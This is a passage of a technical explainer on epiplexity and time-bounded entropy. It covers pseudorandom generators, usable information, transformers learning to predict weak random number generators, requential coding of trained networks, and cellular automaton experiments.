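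A program of perhaps ten thousand bits can generate a million bits of this kind from a 256-bit key. The program contains the cipher, the key and an instruction to count. The file's randomness deficiency is therefore around 990,000 bits, nearly as large as for a million zeros. But someone who trains a model on the first half of the file without knowing the key should expect the model to do no better than chance on the second half. Shannon entropy doesn't reflect this difficulty either. If the key is random, the file's entropy is only 256 bits, because the key determines everything else.

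Limiting how long a program may run doesn't change this, because the cipher is fast. The slow part is finding the key.

### Pseudorandom generators and one-way functions

Cryptographers define randomness relative to an observer with limited time. A pseudorandom generator G stretches a random seed s of k bits into a longer string of n bits. It must satisfy

|Pr[D(G(s)) = 1] − Pr[D(u) = 1]| ≤ ε(k)

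for every fast test D, where u is a string of n fair coin flips and D outputs 1 for the strings it accepts. "Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of k (polynomial time). The gap ε(k) is the test's advantage. It has to be negligible, which means that it eventually falls below 1/k, 1/k², 1/k³ and every other such power. In the strict form of the definition, D may also use a limited amount of prepared advice for each k.

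Martin-Löf's definition of randomness allows every test that a program can carry out, however slowly. No pseudorandom generator could pass them all, because a slow test could try every seed. For a 256-bit seed, that means up to about 10^77 attempts.

Andrew Yao proved in 1982 that a generator passes every fast test exactly when no fast predictor can guess its next bit from the earlier ones noticeably more than half the time. A language model is a predictor of this kind, so good generator output should look like noise to it. The output can also replace true randomness in almost any program. If quicksort, a sorting method that can use random choices, ran measurably slower with a generator's bits than with coin flips, timing it would be a fast test that the generator fails.

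Nobody has proved that pseudorandom generators exist, but cryptographers can build them from one-way functions, if those exist. A function f is one-way if a fast program can compute f(x) from x, but any fast program given f(x) for a random x has only a negligible chance of finding an input that produces it. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate, since no one knows a fast way to factor the product on an ordinary computer.

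One-way functions also separate prediction from compression. For observers with unlimited time, how well a gambler can bet on an infinite sequence matches how far programs can compress its initial segments. Nandakumar, Pulari and colleagues (2024), in *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension*, prove that if one-way functions exist, this match fails for fast gamblers and fast programs. Some sequences then have short, fast programs for their initial segments, but no fast gambler can bet on them as well as that compression would suggest.

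### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from an army that intercepts encrypted messages. By Shannon's definition, the messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, even if nobody can read them. Their alternative measures only what a given set of predictors can use:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

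Here Y is the quantity to predict, X is the observation, and V is the set of predictors available to the observer. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average code length that any predictor in V achieves for Y when given X. H_V(Y) is the lowest average code length that any predictor in V achieves for Y without X.

For example, let Y be the exclusive-or of two independent fair bits. The two bits together determine Y, so their mutual information with Y is one bit. If V contains only logistic regressions, which predict from a weighted sum of the inputs, the usable information is zero, because no weighting of the two bits gives a lower average log loss than always predicting 50%. Adding the product of the two bits as a third input raises the usable information to one bit.

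Processing data can increase usable information but never mutual information, because it only makes existing information easier to use, as *Data Checklist* (2024) explains. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) gives decryption as an example. Usable information also depends on direction, as *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes. An observer limited to fast computation can calculate the product of two large primes exactly, but seems to learn much less about the primes from their product.

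If V contains no restrictions, the measure reduces to Shannon's mutual information. Other choices give other familiar quantities, including the R² of regression.

This measure doesn't count the length of the predictor's description. If V contains every fast function, it also contains the one with the enemy's key built in, so all messages encrypted with that key count as usable. The measure also gives the improvement in prediction but not how much the observer had to learn to achieve it.

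### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* addresses both points with a two-part code under a time limit. Among all programs that meet the limit, the best one is

P* = the P in 𝒫_T that minimises |P| + E[log2(1/P(X))]

and the two parts of its code are

S_T(X) = |P*| and H_T(X) = E[log2(1/P*(X))]

- X is the data source, usually a whole dataset instead of a single example, and E is the average over its possible outputs.
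- T is the time limit, the number of steps allowed for data of a given length.
- 𝒫_T is the set of programs that can do two things within T steps: draw a random sample from their distribution, and state the probability of any given string.
- |P| is the length of the program in bits, and P(X) is the probability it assigns to the data.

S_T, the epiplexity, measures structure, and H_T, the time-bounded entropy, measures what remains random for this observer. Their sum is never less than the Shannon entropy. It exceeds the length of the data by at most a constant, because a short program can always treat the data as coin flips. If two programs tie for the smallest total, the shorter one determines S_T and H_T.

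Cryptographers already had measures of randomness that depend on the observer. For example, one kind of pseudoentropy treats a source as random if no test in a given class can distinguish it from a source with high entropy. Epiplexity adds a separate measure of structure.

The table shows what the definitions give for a million bits from three sources, provided that the generator is secure.

| Source | Shannon entropy | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
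|---|---|---|---|
| 0101… or 1010…, equally likely | 1 bit | a few bits | small constant |
| fair coin flips | 1,000,000 bits | about 1,000,000 bits | small constant |
| generator with a random 256-bit seed | 256 bits | about 1,000,000 bits | small constant |

### Why generator output counts as noise

We can prove the figures for the generator by turning any good compressor into a test. Suppose a fast program P assigned short codes to the generator's output. For each t, a test could accept the strings that P encodes in at most n − t bits. At most 2^(n−t) strings can have codes that short, so coin flips pass with probability at most 2^(−t). The generator's output passes with probability at most 2^(−t) + ε, because otherwise the test would distinguish it from coin flips.

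Summing these probabilities over t from 1 to n shows that the average saving is at most 1 + nε bits, so the time-bounded entropy is at least n − 1 − nε. The program length and the entropy total at most n plus a constant, which leaves at most nε bits plus a constant for the program. The proof uses the strict definition of a generator because P may be long, so the test needs it as prepared advice.

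The seed has to be random for this to work. If the source always emits one particular file, with a fixed 256-bit key, the best program stores the cipher and the key. In the example at the start of this section, the epiplexity would then be about ten thousand bits and the time-bounded entropy would be zero, although a learner without the key would learn nothing from the file. The definition limits how long a program may run but not how long it takes to find that program. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) similarly calls epiplexity "a static, in-principle quantity" that is independent of how learning happens. Practical estimates come closer to describing a real learner, because they encode a network's training run and count the time needed to repeat it.

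### Computation and the order of the data

The same result shows that a deterministic computation can increase the information in data for an observer with limited time. A random 256-bit seed has a time-bounded entropy of about 256 bits, and the million bits computed from it have about a million. A deterministic computation can never increase Shannon entropy, and it can increase Kolmogorov complexity by at most the length of its program plus a constant.

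*From Entropy to Epiplexity* gives a corresponding limit for reversible computations, but the limit depends on the length of the program that reverses them. If a short, fast program can recover the input from the output, the computation adds little. The paper therefore advises anyone producing synthetic data to avoid functions that are easy to reverse.

However, the bits the generator adds are all noise, so the theorem doesn't show that computation can create anything to learn. The paper conjectures that it can, and that the epiplexity of a program's output can exceed the program's length by an arbitrarily large amount. It supports this with experiments on cellular automata and other simple systems, but doesn't prove it.

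For an observer with limited computation, the amount of information in data also depends on its order. By Shannon's definition, learning X and then Y gives the same total information as learning Y and then X. But suppose a file contains two large primes and their product. If the primes come first, the product adds almost no information, since multiplying is fast. If the product comes first, an observer who can't factor it needs additional bits to encode the primes.

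The theorem uses a one-way permutation, a one-way function f that gives every n-bit string a different n-bit output. X is a uniformly random n-bit string and Y = f(X). Predicting X first takes n bits, up to a constant, and Y then adds none because it can be computed from X. Predicting Y first also takes n bits, because Y is uniformly random too, but predicting X from Y then takes additional bits. A fast model that gave the correct X a high probability could be used to invert f, because a sample from it would often be correct. If fast algorithms can invert f at most one time in a million on average, a fast model needs at least about 20 bits on average to encode X given Y.

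Because the function is one-way, the chance of inverting it is smaller than any power of 1/n, so the number of extra bits eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of log2(n). The proof guarantees only this much, which is small compared with n. It also implies that if a fast model predicts well in the easy direction, its predictions in the two directions together violate Bayes' theorem. Order also matters for trained networks, for example when they learn from chess games.

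### How much structure the theory guarantees

The definitions would be of little interest if every source had low epiplexity, but *From Entropy to Epiplexity* proves that some sources have more. The proof uses a pseudorandom function F_K, whose outputs look random to any fast observer without its secret m-bit key K. The source in the proof emits a random string x followed by F_K(x).

A program that stores the key can predict the second part perfectly. A program without it can succeed for only a negligible fraction of keys, since otherwise it could be used to distinguish the function's outputs from random ones. There are at most about 2m programs of up to log2(m) bits. When m is large, even all of these programs together succeed for only a small fraction of keys, so they all fail for some key. The best program for that key must be longer than log2(m) bits.

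This gives a lower bound on epiplexity that grows as log n, where n is the length of the data. For a trillion bits of data, the bound is about 40 bits, up to a constant factor. Natural datasets seem to have far more epiplexity, with estimates that grow as a power of the amount of data. The bound is weak partly because the assumption that a test's advantage is negligible excludes only short programs. The shortest known program that works stores the key and is more than m bits long. A stronger assumption about security would exclude longer programs.

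The theory improves on sophistication in one respect. Every program has to stop within the time limit, so a finite search could in principle find the best one, and Chaitin's theorem no longer rules out a proof that a particular source has high epiplexity. But the search would take far too long, and the existing proof doesn't identify the key.

Epiplexity can also be far from what a learner can extract. In this example, the source's structure is its key, which no fast learner could work out from the data.

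### Which generators transformers can predict

Many commonly used pseudorandom number generators are not designed to be cryptographically secure. They pass standard statistical tests, but a clever enough observer can predict their output. Researchers have used these generators to test how much hidden regularity a transformer can learn.

The simplest is the linear congruential generator, which computes each number from the last:

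x_(t+1) = (a × x_t + c) mod m

A linear congruential generator produces each new number by multiplying the previous one by a, adding c, and taking the remainder after division by m. With a = 5, c = 3 and m = 8, starting from 0, it produces 0, 3, 2, 5, 4, 7, 6, 1 and then repeats. The numbers look jumbled, but in three-digit binary their last digits alternate between 0 and 1. The middle digits repeat every four steps, and the first digits every eight.

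In *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025), Tao, Doshi and colleagues trained transformers on sequences from many such generators and tested them on values of a and c absent from the training data. With m fixed at 2,048, a network with one layer and one attention head was enough to predict the sequences. Its accuracy rose in steps at positions 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. At each step, the network could look back twice as far and copy one more binary digit that had completed its cycle. It then used other earlier numbers to work out the higher digits.

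The network's internal representation grouped the numbers by their remainders after division by 2, 4 and higher powers of two, which is equivalent to grouping them by their last binary digits, even though the network didn't receive the numbers in binary. Networks first learned to copy sequences that repeated within the context. Later, and rather suddenly, they learned the rule behind longer sequences.

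Changing m as well made the task harder. Networks needed at least three layers, and one attention head estimated m from the largest number so far. Replacing that head's output with its output for a sequence with m = 1,024 often made the network switch to predicting numbers below 1,024.

Permuted congruential generators, which include the default generator in the numerical library NumPy, update a hidden state by the same formula, but then shift, combine and rotate its bits and output only some of them. In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) found that transformers could predict several small versions of these generators, again with unseen values of a and c.

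| Generator | Largest m | Earlier numbers needed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, same m as in training | 2^32 | grows roughly as m^(1/4) | 100% |
| Linear, new m | 2^16 | grows roughly as m^(1/4) to m^(1/3) | 60% |
| Permuted, same m as in training | 2^22 | about ½√m | 90% |

Predicting the permuted generator at m = 2^22 required about a thousand earlier numbers, a network with 52 million parameters and a training set of 5.4 billion numbers. For a small linear generator with m = 2^16, a network predicted the 256th bit correctly 95 per cent of the time, even when given only the top bit of each number.

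These versions are far smaller than the generators in use. NumPy's default has a 128-bit state, and if the square-root rule held at that size, prediction would require about 9 × 10^18 earlier outputs. Tao and Barkeshli mention an algebraic attack that recovers the state of a generator this large from 64 outputs, although it can take 20,000 hours of processor time. The attack requires the multiplier, the modulus and the scrambling method, which the transformers do not need. An observer who knows the design can therefore predict output that would look like noise to any transformer trained this way.

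A network's training history matters as much as its size. For a permuted generator with m = 2^20, a network that started from random parameters was only 4 per cent accurate at the 640th number after 75,000 steps, compared with 0.1 per cent for random guessing. Networks that started from parameters trained on a smaller modulus, with a few easier sequences mixed in at first, reached 90 per cent accuracy at every modulus tested. The way numbers are split into tokens also has an effect. For linear generators with a new m, base-256 digits favoured powers of two and base-243 digits favoured powers of three.

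*Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation* (2025) trained a GPT-2-style network on the Mersenne Twister, another common generator, after reducing its 32-bit numbers to 8, 12 or 16 bits. It mainly measured accuracy on the training data, which is weak evidence of how well the network would predict new sequences.

These results don't contradict the theorem about generator output, because none of these generators meets the cryptographic definition. Tao and Barkeshli leave cryptographically secure generators to future work.

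### Does a time limit rescue sophistication?

A time limit alone does not make sophistication a useful measure of structure. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* considers a version of sophistication that replaces Kolmogorov complexity with the length of the shortest program that runs within a time limit. Bloem and colleagues' critique uses a universal machine with a timer. When the timer is set to the same limit, this machine is a valid model of every string, so every string would have the same small sophistication.

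Epiplexity avoids this because a model must also compute the probability of any string within the time limit. The universal machine can easily produce samples by running random bits as a program. But to calculate the probability of one string, it would have to add up the contributions of every program that prints it, and the number of candidates grows exponentially. A fast way to compute this sum would break pseudorandom generators, because it would give their output a far higher probability than almost any string of coin flips.

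A program that learns as it goes is harder to exclude. As in the prequential code, such a program needs to contain only a learning rule, and what it learns appears as extra code length on the early data. The definition allows this if the training fits within the time limit. For a thousand flips of the biased coin in the previous section, the total is 474 bits with Laplace's rule and 475 with a stated bias, so small details of the programming language decide which model is better. Choosing Laplace's rule moves only about five bits from structure into time-bounded entropy, but with a large neural network, choosing a program that learns as it goes could move most of the structure. Requential coding makes this less likely because it usually gives a much shorter code for the trained network, but the definition doesn't prevent it.

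Epiplexity also lacks the independence from the programming language that Bloem and colleagues required. Translating a program into another language adds at most a constant to its length, but it also slows the program down, so a program that just meets the time limit in one language may exceed it in another. Raising the time limit can never lengthen the total code, but it can move bits from noise to structure or from structure to noise.

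Epiplexity also depends on what the observer already knows. Conditional epiplexity, which *Compositional Objectives* (2026) also uses, is the length of the best program when the observer already has some other data. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) gives the example of a market-crisis simulator. A risk model can learn from the simulated prices, but if it also receives the simulator's code, the epiplexity of those prices can collapse.

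Epiplexity therefore answers the specific objection about the universal machine, but not the more general one that a string may have no objective amount of structure. Instead, it defines structure relative to an explicit observer, which is reasonable for someone choosing training data for a particular kind of network. Nobody can search all programs, so in practice the observer is also a particular architecture with a particular training method. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* lists this among its sources of error, and expects that it won't change which of two datasets ranks higher when the gap between them is large. The experiments with random number generators give some reason for caution about that, since two networks with the same architecture and number of training steps could differ widely in what they learned, depending on where training started.

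## Estimating learnable structure from a training run

In practice, we have to use a trained neural network in place of the program that defines a dataset's epiplexity, so we need to know how many bits the network has learned from the data. Qiu and colleagues point out that counting parameters overstates this number, because a network with billions of parameters that has trained on only a few examples has learned very little.

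The two methods in use describe a network by its training run instead of its parameters. Anyone with the architecture, the training rule and the random seed can rebuild the network by repeating its training, so the length of the description depends on how many bits it takes to specify the training data.

### The area above the final loss

The simpler method starts from the prequential code, whose length covers both the data and the trained network. To isolate the network's share, *From Entropy to Epiplexity* subtracts the number of bits that the finished network would need for the same data:

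structure ≈ Σ [log2(1/P_i(Z_i)) − log2(1/P_M(Z_i))]

Z_i is a training example, P_i is the network just before it trains on that example, and P_M is the network at the end. On a plot of loss against the amount of training data, this sum is the area between the loss curve and a horizontal line at the final loss. The area is zero if the loss never falls, small if the loss drops at once and then stays level, and large if it keeps falling for a long time. Excess entropy has the same form, with context length in place of the amount of training data.

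Laplace's rule gives a prequential code of 474.4 bits for the string of 1,000 bits with 100 ones. By the end of the string, the rule assigns a probability of 101/1002 to a one. Using that probability throughout would have given a code of 469.0 bits. The difference of about 5 bits matches the precision to which a thousand flips determine a coin's bias.

| String of 1,000 bits | Prequential code | Code under the final rule | Estimated structure |
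|---|---|---|---|
| no ones | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 100 ones | 474 | 469 | 5 |
| 500 ones | 1,005 | 1,000 | 5 |

The code lengths differ by a factor of a hundred, but the estimates are all tiny because Laplace's rule learns only one number. Even for the evenly split string, the estimate is 5 bits, because the rule doesn't have the coin's fairness built in.

### A power-law learning curve

The loss of a large network often falls as a power of the number of training tokens D:

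loss = E + (D0/D)^β

E is the irreducible loss, D0 sets the scale, and β sets how quickly the loss approaches E. The formula is for a network large enough that its size no longer limits the loss.

To estimate structure from this curve, we also need to know when training should stop. Suppose the dataset to encode has 100 million tokens, and a network that has trained on 50 million others from the same source could lower its loss by another 0.001 bits per token. This would lower the horizontal line under all 50 million training tokens, adding 50,000 bits to the area. But it would also save 0.001 bits on each of the 100 million tokens in the dataset, or 100,000 bits. Further training shortens the total until the network has trained on as many tokens as the dataset contains. With D equal to that number, the area is

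S = β/(1−β) × D0^β × D^(1−β)

For example, let β = 0.5, D0 = 10,000, D = 100 million and E = 2 bits per token. The first factor is 1, the second is 100 and the third is 10,000, so the estimated structure is a million bits. The final loss is 2.01 bits per token, and the whole code divides as follows.

| Part of the code | Bits |
|---|---|
| Estimated structure | 1 million |
| Regularity the network hasn't learned (0.01 bits per token) | 1 million |
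| Irreducible entropy (2 bits per token) | 200 million |

Structure makes up about 0.5 per cent of the total. The estimate of time-bounded entropy is 201 million bits because it includes the million bits of regularity that the network has not learned. On any curve of this form, the network has learned a fraction β of the bits above the irreducible entropy. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* quotes a β of about 0.28 from a published fit for language models, so on such a curve most of the regularity above the irreducible entropy would count as noise.

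Learnable structure grows more slowly than the data. Increasing the data from 100 million tokens to a billion raises the estimate to 3.2 million bits but lowers its share of the total to 0.16 per cent.

The formula also gives a higher estimate when the network learns more slowly. If a badly chosen learning rate made D0 four times as large, the estimate would double to two million bits for the same data. The full procedure guards against this by choosing the training run with the shortest total code. It would reject the badly tuned run, whose total would be 204 million bits rather than 202 million. Researchers therefore train networks of many sizes, record the total code length during training, and keep the best combination of network size and training length for each amount of computation. Taking the area from a single loss curve doesn't provide this protection.

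### Why the area is only a heuristic

The subtraction relies on a theorem about Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest description of an object. Up to small terms, the complexity of the network and data together equals the complexity of the network plus the complexity of the data given the network. However, the prequential code gives only upper bounds on these lengths.

The difference between two upper limits isn't itself an upper limit, because it can be smaller than the true difference. Suppose the network and data together can be described in at most 1,000 bits, and the data given the network in at most 900. Subtracting gives 100 bits for the network. But if the shortest descriptions are 950 and 700 bits, the network contains 250 bits.

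Even if both limits were exact, the theorem would show only that a program of the estimated length exists. The theorem doesn't carry over to programs with a time limit, so that program might run for far longer than the limit allows. Nobody has a procedure for sending the network alone in that many bits, because the receiver of a prequential code has to decode all the training data to get the network.

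Repeated data cause a different problem, because the estimate assumes that each token is new to the network. Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) point this out in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. When they compared parts of a text collection called the Pile, they used only the five largest, because the others would have run out of new text. If a network trained on a million coin flips until it had memorised them, its final loss would be close to zero. The estimate would then count about a million bits of structure from the first pass alone, though nothing in the flips would help predict new ones. Later passes would add more, even though a receiver who had decoded the first pass would already have the data.

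### Requential coding

Requential coding avoids the subtraction by producing a code for the network alone. A network can usually learn as much from one random batch of text as from another, so the code doesn't have to reproduce the exact batches the network trained on and can leave out most of their entropy.

The method uses two networks. The student is the network that the receiver will end up with. The teacher is usually a second network with the same architecture that trains on real data, and only the sender has it. The two sides begin with identical copies of the student, the same training rule and the same random seed, then repeat these steps:

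1. The seed and the student's current predictions define a numbered list of candidate batches, all of them samples from the student.
2. The sender uses the teacher to select one candidate, by a rule that makes the selected batch a random sample from the teacher.
3. The sender transmits the candidate's number.
4. The receiver regenerates that batch from its number and the seed.
5. Both sides train their copies of the student on it, so the copies stay identical.

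To illustrate the selection rule, suppose the student assigns equal probability to heads and tails on a coin flip, while the teacher assigns tails a probability of 0.9. The sender goes through the student's samples in order, accepting every tail and accepting each head with probability 1/9. Tails then make up 90% of accepted flips on average, matching the teacher's prediction. This simple rule uses more bits than necessary, and Qiu and colleagues base their figures on a more efficient one.

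Writing the selected candidate's number takes about as many bits as the KL divergence from the teacher to the student. If the teacher favours batches that the student produces once in 2^k attempts, the sender must search about 2^k candidates, and a number of that size takes about k bits to write. If the student already agrees with the teacher, the first candidate will do, and the message is a few bits long however unpredictable the batch is. A prequential code would still have to encode the batch's full entropy.

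More exactly, the expected length of the message for one batch is at most

KL + 2 log2(1 + KL) + 5.21

The extra terms make sending one flip at a time wasteful. For a batch of 1,000 flips, the divergence in the example is 531 bits and the extra terms add at most 23.

The code is shorter if the teacher stays only slightly ahead of the student. Suppose the probability of heads moves from 0.5 to 0.1 in eight equal steps, and the student catches up after each batch of 1,000 flips. The eight divergences add up to only 77 bits, because the divergence between two similar distributions shrinks roughly with the square of the gap. With the extra terms, the total is about 170 bits instead of about 550. (For a coin, stating the bias directly takes 5 bits. The method is useful for networks whose parameters fill billions.)

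Qiu and colleagues use two techniques to keep the teacher close to the student. The first averages the teacher's recent parameters, so that the student doesn't use bits to follow the teacher's random fluctuations. The second occasionally resets the teacher to a copy of the student, then pauses the student and trains the teacher on real data until its loss returns to the level before the reset. The new teacher predicts as well as the old one but is usually closer to the student. The pause adds no bits because the sender transmits nothing during it.

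### Code lengths

Qiu and colleagues compared the methods on transformers with 100 million parameters, trained on two billion tokens of web text or small images. The requential code used between a tenth and a hundredth as many bits per token as the prequential code. They report that the prequential code was longer than the uncompressed parameters at 32 bits each, so it didn't compress the network. The area above the final loss was also much larger than the requential code, and in the tests in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* it was typically several times larger.

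The area is too large because it approximates a requential code whose teacher is already fully trained when the student starts, which is like moving the coin's bias in one jump instead of eight steps. The two measures mostly ranked datasets in a similar order, especially when the datasets produced similar learning curves, but this isn't guaranteed.

The usual way to shrink a trained network is quantisation, which rounds each parameter to a few bits. The best methods reach about 4 bits per parameter with a small loss of accuracy. The requential code took about 1 bit per parameter for language models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of computation. Quantisation can't go below 1 bit per parameter however little the network has learned, whereas the requential code used fewer bits per parameter as models grew.

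Larger models had shorter codes in absolute terms for a fixed level of performance. On each dataset, Qiu and colleagues measured how many bits each model needed to reach the smallest model's final loss. The number fell as model size grew by two orders of magnitude, up to a billion parameters on one collection of web text. Similarly, averaging the predictions of an ensemble of up to eight networks, each with 77 million parameters, reduced the code length needed to match a single network, although it multiplied the number of parameters.

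This is good evidence against using parameter count to measure what a network has learned. It doesn't quite show that larger networks learn simpler things, because decoding a larger network also takes more computation. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that this explains part of the effect, and suggest that smaller networks might compress further if a larger one helped encode their training data.

### Generalisation guarantees and repeated data

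A short code for a network also limits how far its loss on new data can exceed its training loss. The version of this guarantee for language models depends on C, the length of the code in nats divided by the number of training tokens, plus a negligible term. It says that, with high probability,

expected loss ≤ training loss + C ln V + (Σ + √2) √C

V is the size of the vocabulary, and Σ measures how much the losses vary. The guarantee applies to a slightly smoothed version of the model, whose predictions include a small equal probability for every token.

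With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and 20 training tokens per parameter, a code of 4 bits per parameter gives a margin of at least 2.0 nats per token. At 1 bit per parameter, the margin could be as small as 0.64 nats. Both figures leave out Σ, which would increase them. Guessing at random among all the tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats, so both guarantees are informative, the second much more so.

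Qiu and colleagues computed these guarantees for models of up to a billion parameters. For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, their guarantees were stronger than 4-bit quantisation would give even if it caused no loss of accuracy. The earlier record came from real 4-bit quantisation. The guarantees also improved with scale. For models that predict web text one character at a time, the margin had fallen to 0.26 nats by 247 million parameters. If the bits per parameter keep falling as a power of model size, which is an extrapolation, the margin will eventually vanish.

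Here, "new data" means a newly drawn token after each context in the training data. The theorem's expected loss is an average over those contexts, so the theorem doesn't directly cover new documents. It also applies to the student, which has trained only on the selected samples.

Requential coding still gives a valid code when the teacher trains on the same data repeatedly, since each message records only how the teacher and student differ. Qiu and colleagues tested this with 100 million tokens over several epochs (passes through the data). The training loss kept falling, but after about one epoch the margin in the guarantee grew faster than the loss fell, so the guarantee was best at that point. They read this as a prediction that the model gradually memorises its data and overfits. That is plausible, but when overfitting begins is less certain, because the guarantee is an upper limit and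 can rise while the loss on new data is still falling. The code length also never shrinks, because it still counts information that the student later forgets. A single epoch remains the safer choice for measuring structure in a dataset, because after several epochs the code includes memorised noise.

### How much computation the estimates take

The two 2026 papers give different figures for the computation requential coding needs. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (January) says it is typically 2 to 10 times slower than the prequential method, which requires only ordinary training. Qiu and colleagues (July) put it at 2.33 times the arithmetic of ordinary training, or an extra 0.33 times that amount if copies of the teacher were saved throughout its training.

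The July figure is a count of operations. An ordinary training step has a forward pass, which makes predictions, and a backward pass, which takes about twice as much arithmetic. If the forward pass counts as 1 unit, the step takes 3. Requential coding trains both the student and the teacher, for 6 units, and samples a batch from the teacher, for 1 more. The ratio to an ordinary step is 7/3, or 2.33. With saved copies of the teacher, only the student's training and the sampling are left, so the ratio is 4/3. The "0.33 extra" is therefore in addition to training a second network from the beginning.

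The January range describes speed. The slowdown depends on the software and is smaller for large batches and short sequences. It probably occurs because a network has to generate text one token at a time, while in training it can process all the tokens of an existing text at once. Sampling can therefore take much more time than its share of the arithmetic suggests. The two figures are compatible, and 2.33 falls near the lower end of the range.

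| Task | Arithmetic, compared with one ordinary training run |
|---|---|
| Area above the final loss, from a saved loss curve | almost none |
| Requential code length, with saved teachers | 1.33 |
| Requential code length, with nothing saved | 2.33 |
| Decoding a requential code | about 1 |
| Producing a requential code | grows exponentially with the KL divergence |

These figures leave out the search for good training settings and the extra teacher training after each reset.

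The last row shows why a requential code is much easier to measure than to send. At 1 bit per parameter and 20 tokens per parameter, the code averages 0.05 bits per token, or about 26,000 bits for a batch of half a million tokens. A sender would have to search through roughly 2^26,000 candidates. Splitting the batch into small blocks makes the search faster but the code longer. Qiu and colleagues avoid the search by sampling each batch directly from the teacher, which has the same effect on the student. They add up the KL divergences to find how long the code would be, and calculate that the length of an actual code would probably differ by less than 1 per cent in a run with 100 million parameters.

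### What both methods assume

Both methods assume the receiver already has the architecture, the optimiser (the rule that updates the parameters) and the training settings. Describing these would add little to the code, but the choice of them can change its length much more. A network whose design suits the data needs fewer examples to reach a given loss, which makes the code shorter. The starting parameters also matter. A random start can be described by its seed, but anyone starting from a pretrained network must either count its parameters in the code length or treat everything learned in pretraining as given.

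Requential coding also gives a firmer result for the network than for the data. The length of the code is an upper limit on the shortest program that reproduces the student. Adding the length of the data when encoded with the student gives an upper limit on the shortest two-part code for the data. But epiplexity is only the model part of that shortest code, and a limit on the total doesn't determine how it divides between model and noise. A shorter two-part code might have a longer model and leave less noise.

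Finally, both methods count whatever the network hasn't learned by the end of training as noise. The area estimate does this because it uses the final loss as its floor. In requential coding, the student can learn about the data only through the teacher, so a pattern that the teacher misses never enters the code. This is a serious limitation when learning is sudden. If Tao, Doshi and colleagues had stopped training their transformers shortly before the models learned the rule behind a linear congruential generator, either method would have counted that rule as noise.

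Su and colleagues need an estimate during training, so they use the current loss as the floor. On the power-law curve above, this gives 100,000 bits after a million tokens and a million bits after 100 million tokens. They describe the running estimate as a proxy and leave open whether choosing data to maximise it also maximises epiplexity.

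## Which data contain learnable structure: the experiments

With these two estimators, researchers can train similar networks on different data and compare how many bits each one learns. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* starts with data generated by three very short programs of almost equal length, so any large difference in learnable structure must come from what the programs do when they run.

### Three rules for a row of cells

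An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each holding 0 or 1, that changes in steps. A fixed rule sets every cell's next value from its current value and the values of its two neighbours. Three cells can hold eight combinations of values, so eight bits specify a rule, and there are 256 rules in all. The experiment used three of them:

- Under rule 15, a cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value.
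- Under rule 30, a cell takes its left neighbour's value, or the opposite of it if the cell itself or its right neighbour holds a 1.
- Under rule 54, a cell switches value if at least one neighbour holds a 1.

For each of three rules, the researchers filled rows of 64 cells at random, applied the rule 48 times, and trained transformers to predict the final row from the starting row. Each dataset had 100 million tokens. The starting row determines the final one, so an observer with unlimited time would find nothing random in any of the datasets, but the transformers learned something different from each.

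| Rule | Training loss | Measured structure | Measured randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | fell quickly, then stayed level | little | little |
| 30 | did not fall | almost none | close to the maximum |
| 54 | kept falling slowly | much | moderate |

Rule 15 is easy because it flips every cell at each step, and an even number of flips cancels out. If the ends of the row are joined, the final row is the starting row shifted 48 places, so the network only has to learn to copy. Rule 54 produces patterns that travel along the row and collide, so a network can predict part of the outcome without following every cell.

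Rule 30 gave the networks nothing to learn at 48 steps, but its output isn't always noise. In two other experiments in the same paper, transformers learned to predict the result of 4 or 8 steps about as well as possible. The three rules are also a small sample, one from each of three classes in Stephen Wolfram's scheme (repetitive, chaotic and complex).

According to *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Zhang and colleagues trained models on cellular automata in 2024 and found that complex rules, those in rule 54's class, led to the best performance on other tasks. They ranked the rules with older measures of complexity because epiplexity didn't exist yet. This fits the result for rule 54, but the connection assumes that rule 54 represents its whole class, and the paper presents the rule only as a toy example.

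### Predicting from incomplete inputs

A program that generates data may need fewer skills than one that predicts them. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* illustrates this with an example from Ilya Sutskever. To predict the culprit's name at the end of a murder mystery, a model has to work it out from the clues, but the novelist may have picked the culprit first and written the clues afterwards.

The first experiment used random rows of 32 bits and four steps of rule 30. The network was given the starting row with its first h bits removed and had to predict the result. Its loss settled at h bits, because the missing bits were the only source of uncertainty. The computation needed to reach that loss grew exponentially with h. This would make sense if the network were testing all 2^h ways of filling in the missing bits and discarding those that conflicted with the output so far. As long as h was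 small enough for the network to succeed, removing more bits raised the measured structure, although it hardly lengthened the generating program.

A second experiment used sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one before. For every sequence, the researchers drew a random table with one row for each of eight symbols, giving the probabilities of the next symbol. They hid h of the rows, showed the network the rest, and had it predict 512 symbols. The network could look up the probabilities in the visible rows but had to estimate those in the hidden rows from the transitions it had already seen.

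A network can rely on lookup alone when no rows are hidden, but only estimation helps when all eight are. When some rows are hidden, it needs both skills, and the measured structure was higher than at either extreme. The final loss matched the value calculated for a predictor that does both. Networks learned lookup before estimation, even though the program that generated the data does no estimation.

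These results agree with the paper's conjecture that a predictor can need far more structure than the generating program contains. They don't prove it, because a programmer could write the estimating procedure in a few lines. The experiments measured how many bits of structure a transformer had to learn, but the shortest adequate program could be much smaller.

### When brute force becomes affordable

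The same doubt applies to rule 54. A tiny program can apply the rule 48 times, so an observer with time to run it needs to learn very little structure. If the measured value is large because the network's computation is limited, it should fall sharply once the network has enough compute to run the simulation.

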